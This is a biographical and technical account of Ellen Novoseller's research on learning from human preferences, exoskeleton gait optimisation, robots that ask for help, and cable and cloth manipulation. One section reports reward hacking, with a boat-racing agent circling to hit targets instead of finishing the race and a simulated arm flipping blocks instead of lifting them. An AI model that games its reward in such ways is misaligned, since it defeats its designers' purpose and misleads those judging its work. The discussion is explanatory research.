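# Ellen Novoseller: career and research on machines that learn from human feedback

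## Her career and the problem she works on

Ellen Novoseller is an American research electrical engineer who studies how robots and other learning systems can take guidance from people. She works at the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), part of the US Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM). Her web page describes her subject as human-guided machine learning and lists first among her interests human-in-the-loop learning, in which a person gives feedback while the system is learning and the system adapts to it.

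Much of her work is about how machines can learn from people who can judge a machine's behavior but can't write a formula for what makes it good. Someone wearing a walking exoskeleton, or watching a robot tidy a room, can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one, but won't sit through thousands of attempts. The method therefore has to learn from few answers, and from the kinds of answers that people give well.

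### From eye surgery to human feedback

Novoseller received her bachelor's degree from the University of Southern California in 2014, according to the commencement programme for her doctoral class (Caltech, 2021). Her early papers appeared under her former name, Ellen Feldman, and the first of them concerns surgical tools. Retinal surgeons need steady hands and must press on the tissue very lightly. In *Towards Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery*, Gonenc, Feldman and colleagues (2014) addressed both needs by joining motorised, force-sensing micro-forceps to a handheld device that cancels tremor. The work came out of Johns Hopkins University. A grant report reproduced on Grantome, a research grant website, lists the paper among the publications of students from the university's 2013 summer programme for undergraduates, with a star beside her name.

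As a doctoral student at Caltech, she next studied paralysis. Epidural stimulation sends current through electrodes just outside the membrane around the spinal cord, and some paralysed patients can stand while the current is on. In *Modeling Motor Responses of Paraplegics under Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation*, Feldman and Burdick (2017) combined data from stimulated patients with computer models of the cord to look for features of the electric field associated with the ability to stand. The model, which they explain in an accompanying technical report, divides the cord and nearby tissue into small elements and solves the field equations numerically across them. They located the regions of the cord that mattered most for standing, and found that the most informative features of the field agreed with the existing theory of nerve fibres. These findings are correlations, and the paper does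 not offer a treatment, but Feldman and Burdick proposed further uses for the work, including algorithms that would search for the best stimulation settings for patients.

That search has much in common with the problems she worked on later. There are many possible settings, each test takes a patient's time and effort, and nobody has a formula for the best setting. In her doctoral thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2021), Novoseller counts spinal cord therapy among the successes of learning from comparisons and cites clinical trials by Yanan Sui, Joel Burdick and others.

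She defended the thesis on 30 November 2020 and received her PhD in Control and Dynamical Systems in 2021. Her advisers were Burdick, a roboticist, and Yisong Yue, who works on machine learning. The other members of her committee were Aaron Ames, Richard Murray and Dorsa Sadigh. Ames and Sadigh also co-authored work with her on fitting a robotic exoskeleton's walk to its wearer.

In January 2021 she moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as a Computing Innovation Fellow. CRA's official list of fellows, *CIFellows 2020 For the Record*, lists her mentor as Ken Goldberg, who leads the robotics group AUTOLAB, and her project as "Human-in-the-loop Robotic Manipulation of Deformable Objects". In practice, these objects were cloth and cables. She was still in Goldberg's group when Wonderfest, a science outreach organisation, named her one of its Science Envoys for 2022. She then moved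 to ARL, first as a postdoctoral fellow with Nicholas Waytowich and later in her present post. Her research there has covered ratings, the combined preferences of crowds, and military command decisions.

### Learning from rewards and learning from comparisons

A robot vacuuming a living room is always in some state, which includes its position, the furniture around it, and the part of the floor it has covered. When it takes an action, such as turning left, the state changes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one cleaning run is a trajectory.

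Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward comes from a reward function, which gives a numerical score for how well the learner is doing. For the vacuum robot, a programmer might add one point per gram of dust collected and subtract one for every minute spent. The robot tries various routes and shifts towards the policies that earned more points. If its actions never changed the state, and it only chose one of five suction levels each morning, this would be a simpler task called a bandit problem, named after the slot machines a gambler chooses between.

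The cost of learning also needs a measure. Regret is the total value lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. If the best possible run has the value *u\** and the robot's run number *t* has the value *u*ₜ, then the regret after *T* runs is

R(T) = (u\* − u₁) + (u\* − u₂) + … + (u\* − u_T).

Suppose the best run is worth 10 to the owner and the robot's first four runs are worth 6, 5, 9 and 10. The regret is 4 + 5 + 1 + 0 = 10. The second run was worse than the first because the robot tried something new. If it had repeated its first run all four times, the regret would have been 16 and would have grown by 4 with every further run. To keep regret low, a learner has to balance exploring actions whose value it does not yet know against exploiting the ones that have done best so far.

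All of this assumes that the robot receives a number after it acts. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the owner instead watches two runs and says which was better. This answer, called a pairwise preference, replaces the hand-written reward function. The learner typically assumes that each run has a utility, an unobserved value to the owner that explains the owner's answers, and infers these utilities from the answers.

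Working backwards from the owner's answer is hard. The owner may prefer Tuesday's run to Monday's, but each run contained hundreds of turns, and the answer doesn't show which ones mattered. The owner may have liked the neat path along the skirting board, or the fact that the robot stayed away from the cat. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The answer is also relative, so it doesn't show whether Tuesday's run was excellent or Monday's was dreadful.

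People can also give other kinds of qualitative feedback. In coactive feedback, the owner suggests an improvement to the run just shown, such as a slower pass near the table. In ordinal feedback, the owner puts each run in one of several ordered categories, such as bad, neutral or good.

### The case against numerical scores

In the introduction to her thesis, Novoseller writes that people are unreliable when they put numbers on things, and that their scores may drift over time. This is a reason not to ask the owner for marks out of ten, even though doing so would allow the learner to keep using standard methods. An owner who gives a run 7 in the first week may give the same run 5 in the third, having seen better ones since, and the learner would treat the drop as information about the run. Asking the owner to compare two runs largely avoids this problem, because the owner judges both by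 the same standard that day.

A programmer could instead write the reward function in advance, without asking the owner for feedback. But Novoseller warns that a badly specified reward can be worse than a noisy one. In her simplest example, which also applies to the vacuum robot, a robot might knock over a vase to clean an area more quickly. The floor gets cleaned, but nobody thought to include the damage in the reward function.

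Reward hacking goes further, in that the learner scores highly on the stated reward while defeating its designer's purpose. Novoseller gives the example of a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016. The designers wanted the agent to finish the course, but the reward came from hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they regenerated. It crashed into other objects, caught fire and never finished the race, but this behaviour maximised its reward.

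Her other example comes from a 2017 paper by Ivaylo Popov and colleagues, in which a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack blocks. A block has to be lifted before it can sit on another one, so the agent earned reward for raising the side of the block that initially faced down. Flipping the block over also raised that side to one block's height above the table, so the agent learned to do that instead of picking the block up.

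Novoseller cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on practical ways learning systems can go wrong, when she discusses side effects and reward hacking. She uses it to support her point that a person's judgement of actual behaviour can be a safer guide than a formula written beforehand. She describes the purpose of her work mostly as helping individuals. In her thesis she describes robots that do household chores, improve surgery and assist people with impaired mobility, and writes that such devices should adapt to their users "quickly, reliably, and safely". On her web page she hopes for algorithms that support people in personalised ways, and a Wonderfest profile from her Berkeley years, *Ellen Novoseller*, adds the hope of a better quality of life for people with limited mobility.

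The boat and the block are good evidence for only part of her argument. They show what can happen when a formula replaces a person's judgement, but not whether people score badly, because no person scored the agent in either case. The real strength of comparisons is that a person who had compared a flipped block with a lifted one would have caught the error at once. But the owner of the vacuum robot can only object to a broken vase that she has noticed, and a learner that infers utilities from her answers still maximises an estimate, which may be wrong wherever she has answered few questions. Comparisons make reward hacking less likely in cases like these two, but I see no reason in the argument to think that they rule it out.

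### What a comparison costs

Novoseller concedes that a pairwise preference yields only a single bit of information. That is the maximum, reached only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person never errs. A mark out of ten could in principle carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The arithmetic shows how quickly errors eat into the supply. With perfect answers and perfectly chosen questions, ten comparisons can pick out one option among 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the person answers correctly nine times in ten, each answer carries at most

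1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

and the same search needs about nineteen comparisons on average, even in the ideal case. Real learners need more, since they can seldom find the question that splits the remaining options evenly.

But the number of trials is limited. Novoseller cites Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh, who judged in 2008 that asking a user more than 50 questions would be unacceptable in a real application. In a clinic, the cost of laboratory time may set the limit. She therefore emphasizes sample efficiency, which means learning as much as possible from each trial.

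Paul Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work taught agents to play Atari games from human comparisons, had already tried to minimise the number of questions put to people. Methods of this type typically assume that the machine can easily run many simulations between questions. That is reasonable for a video game, but when a robot works with a person, an accurate simulation may not exist, and carrying out a trial can take as long as asking about it. Novoseller therefore aims for low regret over all the trials, which also makes sense for the person, who has to experience the bad trials.

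A robot can learn more from a fixed number of trials if it collects more than one kind of feedback from each. The vacuum robot's owner could say that today's run was better than yesterday's and add that the robot should slow down near the table. Novoseller combines these two kinds of feedback, called pairwise preferences and coactive feedback. The suggestion requires no extra trial and, unlike a comparison alone, indicates a direction for improvement.

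She also saw a gap in the theory. By 2020 preference-based RL had worked in Atari games, simulated robots and studies of autonomous driving, but the field lacked formal frameworks for analysing its algorithms, including any general way to bound their regret. Her doctoral work addressed both problems. She developed one algorithm alongside a regret analysis, and she and her colleagues tested two more on people walking in an exoskeleton.

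## Caltech: learning from preferences and fitting an exoskeleton's walk

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) presented the Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) algorithm and analyzed its regret. DPS suits tasks like vacuuming, in which each action changes the state and a person compares whole runs.

### How Dueling Posterior Sampling works

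DPS has to learn where each action leads and how much the owner values each combination of state and action. For both it keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers given all the data so far. A round goes like this:

1. DPS draws one possible world at random from the two posteriors. The draw fixes every transition probability and every utility, and likelier worlds come up more often.
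2. It computes the policy that would be best if that world were the real one, working backwards from the last step of the run.
3. It draws a second world independently and computes the best policy for that one too.
4. The robot carries out both policies, and the owner says which run was better.
5. DPS updates both posteriors.

In the early rounds the two worlds tend to differ a lot, so the robot tries very different routes. As the posteriors narrow, the draws become more alike and the robot mostly repeats what works. Comparing two random draws comes from Self-Sparring, a bandit algorithm by Yanan Sui and colleagues.

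Updating the transition probabilities is easy, because the robot can see where each action took it. The utilities are harder, because of the credit assignment problem. DPS assumes that a run's utility is the sum of the utilities of its steps. A run then reduces to a tally of how often each kind of step occurred, and only the difference between two tallies affects the owner's answer. In the simplest version, Bayesian linear regression, the estimated utilities are

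r̂ = (λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the difference between the tallies in comparison *i*, yᵢ is +½ or −½ depending on the answer, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the estimates start out pulled towards zero.

Suppose there are only three kinds of step: along the wall, across the open floor, and near the cat. Tuesday's run has three more wall steps than Monday's and three fewer near the cat, and the owner prefers Tuesday's. With λ = 1, the estimates become +0.08 for a wall step and −0.08 for a step near the cat, because one comparison can't show which difference mattered. In the next pair, the owner prefers the run with three fewer wall steps and three more on the open floor. The estimates are now 0 for the wall, +0.15 for the open floor and −0.15 for the cat, so the owner's first preference is now explained entirely by the fewer steps near the cat.

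### Tests in simulation

Novoseller and her co-authors tested DPS on three simulated tasks, with a program instead of people giving the feedback. The program compared two runs by their total rewards, to which DPS had no access, and sometimes gave the wrong answer.

RiverSwim has six states and two actions, and its small reward is so easy to find that a learner may stop exploring before it finds the much larger one. The second task was a set of random environments with ten states and five actions. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill, and a run can last 500 steps.

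The paper compares DPS with two other algorithms. Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) also learns from preferences, but it explores by taking random actions part of the time. Posterior sampling RL receives the true reward after every step, so its performance is the best that could be expected of a preference learner. Over 100 runs of each algorithm, DPS clearly beat EPMC and was competitive with posterior sampling RL. The Mountain Car results slightly overstate DPS's advantage over EPMC, because EPMC assumes that the two runs being compared start in the same state, and the starting states there were random. Oddly, most versions of DPS did better in RiverSwim with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones. The paper's explanation is that near-perfect answers make it harder to get away from the small reward.

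These environments are tiny compared with the Atari games used by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Mountain Car, the largest, has 300 combinations of state and action when position and speed are each divided into ten levels. Christiano's agents learned from the screen, and people gave feedback on less than one per cent of what the agents did. Learning from so little feedback depends on fast simulation. DPS gets an answer after every pair of runs, because skipping a two-second question saves almost no time when a robot needs an hour to clean a room.

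### What she proved about regret

The owner experiences both runs, so the regret in each round is 2u\* − u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two policies and u\* is the value of the best policy.

In her thesis, Novoseller proves that DPS is consistent. With a probability that the designer can set close to 1, the chance that DPS picks a policy that isn't optimal falls to zero over time, even if the robot starts without knowing where its actions lead. The average regret per round therefore falls to zero too. But consistency doesn't limit how many rounds this takes, and a person in a clinic can complete only so many.

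To get a rate, she uses a quantity that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced for ordinary bandits. The information ratio is

Γ = (expected regret in this round)² / (information gained in this round about which policy is best).

If the ratio is small, every round is either cheap or instructive. The learner can't gain more information in total than it lacked at the start, an amount called the entropy H. So if the ratio never exceeds some ceiling Γ, the expected regret after N rounds is at most

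√(Γ × N × H).

She proves this step for DPS when the transition probabilities are known. The remaining step is to find an upper bound on the ratio. She conjectures but does not prove that the ratio never exceeds S × A, the number of states times the number of actions. If she is right, the regret is at most S√(A N h ln A), where h is the number of steps in a run.

An environment with four states, two actions and three steps per run has 4,096 possible policies. The bound on total regret is about 258 after 1,000 rounds, out of a worst possible total of 1,000. After 4,000 rounds it is about 516 out of 4,000, so the bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

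Novoseller supports the conjecture with 1,760 simulations, and the estimated ratio stayed below the ceiling in all of them. It sometimes came extremely close in the bandit problems but stayed well below in the RL problems. The method overstates the ratio, so the estimates are conservative. However, only 200 of the simulations used yes-or-no preferences; the others used a noisy number for the difference between two options. The learner also always knew the correct noise model. The RL environments had at most nine combinations of state and action, because storing every pair of policies for larger ones took too much memory. The simulations are decent evidence for small problems, but the bound is supposed to hold for large ones too.

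The paper makes a stronger claim than the thesis. In the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2020, Novoseller and colleagues say they prove an asymptotic regret rate of S√(2AT log A), where T is the total number of steps, without assuming known transitions. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first regret guarantee for preference-based RL. Yet in the thesis, which Novoseller defended a few months after the conference, the upper bound on the information ratio is a conjecture.

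She doesn't explain the change in her chapter on DPS, but a remark there suggests a reason. The √(Γ × N × H) bound needs draws from an exact posterior, but to prove consistency she draws utilities from a distribution widened by a factor that grows with the number of rounds. The widening keeps restoring uncertainty, so the total information gained no longer has a limit. The paper combines this widened distribution with the information-ratio argument. In the thesis, the two guarantees apply to slightly different versions of DPS, and it seems safest to treat consistency as proved and the rate as conjectured.

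In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) later proved finite-time regret bounds for the problem, though not for DPS. The bounds grow roughly with √T, whether or not the transitions are known. They also cover preferences that depend on the run as a whole, such as its order of events, and not just on a sum over steps. But the proofs are for different algorithms, so they don't settle Novoseller's conjecture, and the paper credits DPS only with "asymptotically sublinear regret". It adds that under her narrower assumption, standard techniques for linear bandits would easily give regret guarantees. Novoseller had tried to apply those techniques to DPS and found that they failed, because both runs add to its regret but it learns only from the difference between them, so it learns nothing about utilities from two identical runs.

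### CoSpar: choosing a comfortable walk

The exoskeleton work was a simpler kind of problem, but its trials were much more demanding. Atalante, made by the French company Wandercraft, is a motorised frame for the legs and hips. It has 12 powered joints and can walk without crutches. Engineers compute its gaits in advance and store them in a library, so choosing one is a bandit problem in which the algorithm picks a gait and the user walks in it and gives feedback.

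The method that generates the gaits makes them stable but doesn't make them comfortable, and nobody has a formula for comfort. Minimising the energy that the wearer burns, as other exoskeleton researchers have done, didn't help here because Atalante does the walking and needs no effort from the user. So the team asked users to compare gaits, which only requires them to remember the previous one.

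CoSpar, the first algorithm for this task, assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. It represents the user's preferences with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves or surfaces. Before each trial, it draws one at random and picks the gait at its highest point. The user walks in that gait and compares it with the previous one.

Users make mistakes, especially when two gaits feel much the same. In the version that the team later adopted, the probability that a user prefers gait *a* to gait *b* is

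P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b)) / c)),

where f is the gait's utility to the user and c sets the amount of noise. If gait *a* is better by 0.5 and c = 0.5, the user picks it 73% of the time. At c = 0.1 this rises to 99%. With equal utilities the answer is a coin toss, whatever the noise.

The original CoSpar used a bell-curve formula instead, which made it less tolerant of user mistakes. When the gap is five times c, the formula above predicts a wrong answer about once in 150 comparisons, while the bell curve predicts one in about 3.5 million. Under the bell curve, a single slip by a tired user could therefore force a large change in the estimated utilities.

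CoSpar also takes coactive feedback, in which the user suggests an improvement. A user who has walked with 12 cm steps can ask for slightly longer ones, and the algorithm records a preference for 13 cm over 12 cm without anyone walking at 13 cm. The user may be wrong about a gait they haven't tried, so the designer can give suggestions less weight than comparisons. On 100 artificial preference surfaces with two parameters, suggestions improved the results in every setting the team tried.

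Three able-bodied people then tested CoSpar on Atalante. Each completed 20 trials, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Afterwards, each person walked in the gaits with the highest and lowest estimated utility and one in between, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits as the model predicted. Guessing would produce this result once in 216 attempts, but the test was easy because the gaits' estimated utilities were far apart. One of the three also tried two pairs of parameters, step length with duration and step length with width, and the blind rankings were again consistent with the model.

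### LineCoSpar: six parameters at once

CoSpar keeps a utility estimate for every gait in the library and a measure of how each gait's utility relates to every other's. With ten values for each of six parameters, the library would hold a million gaits, and the table of these relationships would have a trillion entries. The algorithm was already inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five.

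Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this by searching along one line at a time. Before each trial, their algorithm, LineCoSpar, draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates best. One line might combine longer steps with a little more pelvis tilt. The algorithm considers only evenly spaced gaits on that line and gaits the user has already tried or suggested. With ten points on the line, that is at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, however many parameters there are. A single line can miss the best gait, but each trial uses a new one. The team adapted an existing optimisation method, LineBO, by adding preferences and suggestions.

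Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton took part. LineCoSpar adjusted their step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each volunteer did 30 trials in about an hour. They then compared the predicted best gait with four random ones, without being told that the learning phase was over.

The predicted gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four volunteers preferred it every time and one did so three times out of four, but another preferred it only once. If every answer had been a coin toss, 20 or more wins would occur about once in 1,300 attempts, so the algorithm had learned something about these people as a group. The evidence for any one person is much weaker, because four wins out of four happen by luck one time in 16. A random gait is also easy to beat. The team did not have volunteers compare their own predicted gait with another volunteer's,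 which would have shown whether the algorithm had found a personal fit or just a gait that most people like.

People do seem to differ. The predicted best step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range available, and the tallest volunteer had the shortest. Tucker and colleagues looked for a physical explanation and concluded that a formula favouring dynamic walking captured the preferences of five volunteers, while the sixth preferred a more static walk that keeps the body's weight over the feet. But by their own figures, the dynamic formula predicted only half the answers of one of those five volunteers and 37.5% of another's. A broader formula with four terms did better for both.

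### Her part, and what came next

In her thesis, Novoseller lists her contributions to each paper. For DPS, she lists the project's conception, the algorithm, the theoretical analysis, the simulations and the writing. The exoskeleton papers, CoSpar and LineCoSpar, were joint work with Aaron Ames's group, and Maegan Tucker is the first author of both. For CoSpar, Novoseller lists contributions to the conception, the algorithm, the simulations, the exoskeleton trials, the analysis and the writing. For LineCoSpar, she again lists work on the algorithm and the trials, but she describes her role in the simulations as mentoring and direction, and she doesn't list the analysis of results. She names Tucker and Myra Cheng as her main collaborators. The gait-generation method came from earlier research on two-legged robots, including work by Ames.

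The CoSpar paper won best conference paper and best paper on human-robot interaction at the 2020 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA). Novoseller describes the work as the first use of preference-based learning to optimise dynamic, crutchless exoskeleton walking.

CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on the gaits that a user seems to like, so they leave the rest of the utility surface poorly known. Understanding why some gaits are uncomfortable requires knowing the rest too. In *ROIAL*, a paper for the 2021 ICRA conference, Kejun Li, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues set out to map the surface with their next algorithm, Region of Interest Active Learning (ROIAL). It picks the gait whose feedback should be most informative, but avoids gaits that it predicts the user will find very uncomfortable. Users compare gaits and also put each one in an ordered category, and the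 algorithm uses the categories to determine which regions to avoid. Three people without disabilities tested it with four gait parameters. The maps showed which parameters most influenced each person's answers, and where the three people agreed.

All of the exoskeleton trials described so far involved able-bodied people, though the device is for people who can't walk unaided. Someone with no feeling in their legs may judge comfort by different signs, such as balance or pressure on the trunk. Tucker and colleagues named trials with paraplegic users as a next step, and Tucker later reported trials with two such users in her thesis. Those trials are more relevant to the device's intended use than further trials with able-bodied volunteers would be, but two people are too few to show how well the method works for paraplegic users in general.

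The team also wanted a method for preferences that change over time. LineCoSpar treats answers from the first and thirtieth trials as evidence about the same fixed utilities. That may be reasonable for a single hour, but a person who wears an exoskeleton every day could come to prefer a faster walk than they first chose. For DPS, Novoseller and colleagues hoped to relax the assumption that fixed utilities explain a person's answers at all, and to find models that stay manageable with many more states and actions.

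## Berkeley: robots that ask for help and handle cloth and cables

Novoseller's fellowship project at Berkeley dealt with tasks that robots could not yet do reliably, such as flattening a crumpled cloth or untangling a cable. Her fellowship was part of the Computing Innovation Fellows programme, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) set up in response to the pandemic with money from the US National Science Foundation. Some universities had cancelled job interviews in spring 2020, and computer scientists feared a collapse in academic hiring.

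Six numbers describe a cup's position and orientation. A cloth can bend anywhere, so no short list of numbers describes its shape. Even a coarse simulation that treats it as a grid of 25 by 25 points has to track 1,875 coordinates. Parts of a cloth or cable can also block the camera's view of other parts, and pulling on one part can move or tighten another that the robot can't see.

### When to hand over control

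In imitation learning, a robot learns a policy by copying a person's demonstrations or corrections. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a neural network learns to predict what the person did in each state. If the robot makes a small mistake, the cloth ends up in a shape that no demonstration included, the next action is worse, and the errors accumulate. In interactive imitation learning, a person takes over when things go wrong, and the robot adds the corrections to its training data.

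But someone then has to watch the robot or put up with interruptions. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured this burden as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs, with time counted in actions. Suppose a switch takes as long as five actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 5 × 20 + 20 = 120, while two interventions of ten actions each cost only 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

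LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer interventions. It builds on SafeDAgger, an earlier algorithm in which the robot hands over control when it predicts that its next action would differ too much from the person's. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when the robot should take control back, so a single wrong prediction can end an intervention after one action. At that stage, LazyDAgger instead compares the person's actual action with the one the robot would have taken. It returns control to the robot only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold than the one for handing over control, which keeps control from constantly switching. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions, so that the robot learns from corrections in a wider range of states.

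In three simulated walking tasks, with a program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. The team then had a person supervise a two-armed ABB YuMi robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line up the corners and fold it into a triangle. The robot had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn during the test, so the test compared only the rules for handing over control. Behaviour cloning alone never finished the task in ten trials. SafeDAgger finished twice and LazyDAgger eight times.

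Across its ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, compared with 53 switches and 34 human actions for SafeDAgger. By the formula above, LazyDAgger is less of a burden whenever a switch takes more than 9/32 (about 0.28) of the time one action takes, which in practice it almost always will. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have, a problem that longer interventions can't fix.

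### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that a difference between the robot's action and the person's often doesn't matter. A gripper can take many paths through empty air, but it has little room for error when it closes on an object. ThriftyDAgger instead decides when to ask for help by estimating two things.

The first is novelty, which the team estimates by training five policies on different random samples of the person's actions. If the policies propose similar actions, the state is probably familiar, but if they disagree, the robot has few examples to copy.

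The second is risk. Another network estimates the robot's probability of finishing the task from its current state, slightly discounted for delay, and risk is one minus that estimate. The risk measure catches states that the robot has often seen but handles badly, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over.

The robot hands control to a person if either novelty or risk is above the threshold set for it. It takes control back only when its intended action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

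The user chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as in 1% of time steps. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited lie above it. If the robot has visited 10,000 states, the 100 most novel are above one threshold and the 100 riskiest are above the other. The algorithm recalculates the thresholds after every run.

The robot can ask for help more often than its budget suggests. In a simulated task with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%, for a total of almost 2%. The budget also doesn't limit how long the person has to help after each request.

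A robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger, 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the person watches and decides when to step in. When the team removed either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger, its score fell to 49, so both seem to matter. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as interventions chosen by an expert. But over 10,000 training steps, the person performed 4,153 actions for ThriftyDAgger and only 1,705 for HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage could come from having more than twice as many corrections to copy. In a harder block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger scored 52 and HG-DAgger 56, again with more human actions for ThriftyDAgger.

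The user study makes a better case for it. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task, using all four methods in random order. With the three methods in which the robot asks for help, they played a card-matching game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and had no time for cards. These are the averages per person:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
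|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – |

Here ThriftyDAgger completed more tasks with less human work. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load than with SafeDAgger or HG-DAgger, though about the same as with LazyDAgger. The study had only ten participants and a short session, but the gap in completed tasks is large compared with the variation between participants.

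The team also tested ThriftyDAgger on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Working alone, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 after HG-DAgger and none after behaviour cloning. The difference between the first two could easily be luck. With help available, the robot succeeded every time with both interactive methods.

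*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still uses ThriftyDAgger as its example of robots that request help, and notes that the method's success depends on accurate estimates of both novelty and risk. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a newer method, AIM, which learns to imitate a person's decisions about when to step in, so it requests help less often as the robot improves. AIM beat earlier methods in simulated driving and grid worlds, but the paper reports no tests with real people.

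Ryan Hoque and Ashwin Balakrishna are the first two authors on both DAgger papers. Novoseller is eighth of nine authors on LazyDAgger and third of six on ThriftyDAgger. Daniel Brown, who also worked with her on cloth and on preferences, co-authored both papers. Ken Goldberg is the last author on both.

### Untangling a long cable

In her best-known cable paper, the robot works without human help, though people labelled images to train the system. *Disentangling Dense Multi-Cable Knots* (2021), an earlier paper by Vainavi Viswanath, Jennifer Grannen, Priya Sundaresan, Novoseller and others, describes a system that separated up to three short cables with 80.5% success. Longer cables are harder to untangle because the slack can hide a knot or form a new one.

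*Autonomously Untangling Long Cables* (Viswanath, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for untangling single cables up to 3 metres long, which the team tested on a 2.7-metre USB cable. The YuMi robot first looks for the two ends. If it finds both, it pulls them apart to spread out the cable. Otherwise it picks the cable up and shakes it. A neural network then detects knots. When there is one, the robot puts both grippers inside the knot and pulls its arms apart while wiggling them. The team added small "feet" to the grippers so that they can either pinch the cable or hold it loosely enough to let it slide.

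If the network finds no knot, the robot checks by pulling the cable through one gripper from end to end. It holds the cable above the table so that loose loops fall out and knots stay. If it reaches the far end without finding a knot, it stops.

The robot untangled 8 of 12 cables with one knot (67%) and 6 of 12 with two knots (50%), but it detected that it had finished in only 4 of those 14 successes. Twisted loops often looked like knots, so it kept working until time ran out. Viswanath and colleagues preferred this error to leaving a knot in the cable, and the robot wrongly declared a cable untangled only once in 36 trials. However, handling a cable that is already straight can tangle it again. In 12 further trials that started with an unknotted cable, the robot correctly reported no knots in eight. In some of the others, it made a new knot or moved the cable off the table.

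The paper won the Best Systems Paper Award at the 2022 Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference. Viswanath, Kaushik Shivakumar and Justin Kerr share first authorship, and Novoseller is fifth of ten authors. Goldberg's group continued the work without her. Later that year, *SGTM 2.0* (Shivakumar, Viswanath and colleagues, 2022) reported 83% success on cables about 3 metres long with one or two knots. The robot estimated its own uncertainty and moved the cable to get a better view. In 70% of trials, it recognised that it had finished.

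### How much simulation is enough?

Novoseller had a larger role in the cloth paper, which acknowledges her fellowship and lists her and Satvik Sharma as equal first authors. *Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies* (Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) is about when to stop training a cloth-smoothing policy in simulation and put it on a real robot. With too little training the policy is unreliable, but with too much it may learn quirks of the simulator that real cloth doesn't share. Testing on the real robot throughout training would show when to switch, but it is slow and can be unsafe.

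The policy learned by copying a program that had access to the exact positions of the cloth's corners in the simulator. Each round of training added ten demonstrations, up to 200 rounds. To decide when to stop, the team tried measuring how well the policy smoothed simulated cloth and how much five separately trained policies disagreed, a measure much like novelty in ThriftyDAgger. For each measure, they tried stopping when it reached a set value and stopping when it no longer changed.

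Training stopped after 111 or 117 rounds with the disagreement signal, and after 171 or 153 with the performance signal. On the YuMi robot, the cloth began crumpled, covering about half its full area. The two policies chosen by disagreement spread it to an average of 93.7% and 87.2% of its full area, while the two chosen by performance reached 87.5% and 86.8%. The policy trained for all 200 rounds reached 88.0%.

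Stopping after a little over half the training did no visible harm. Each policy had only four trials on the real cloth, too few to show which stopping rule is best. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may come from random variation in training. They also tested only one task and one simulator, and the method saves simulated training, which usually takes fewer resources than physical trials.

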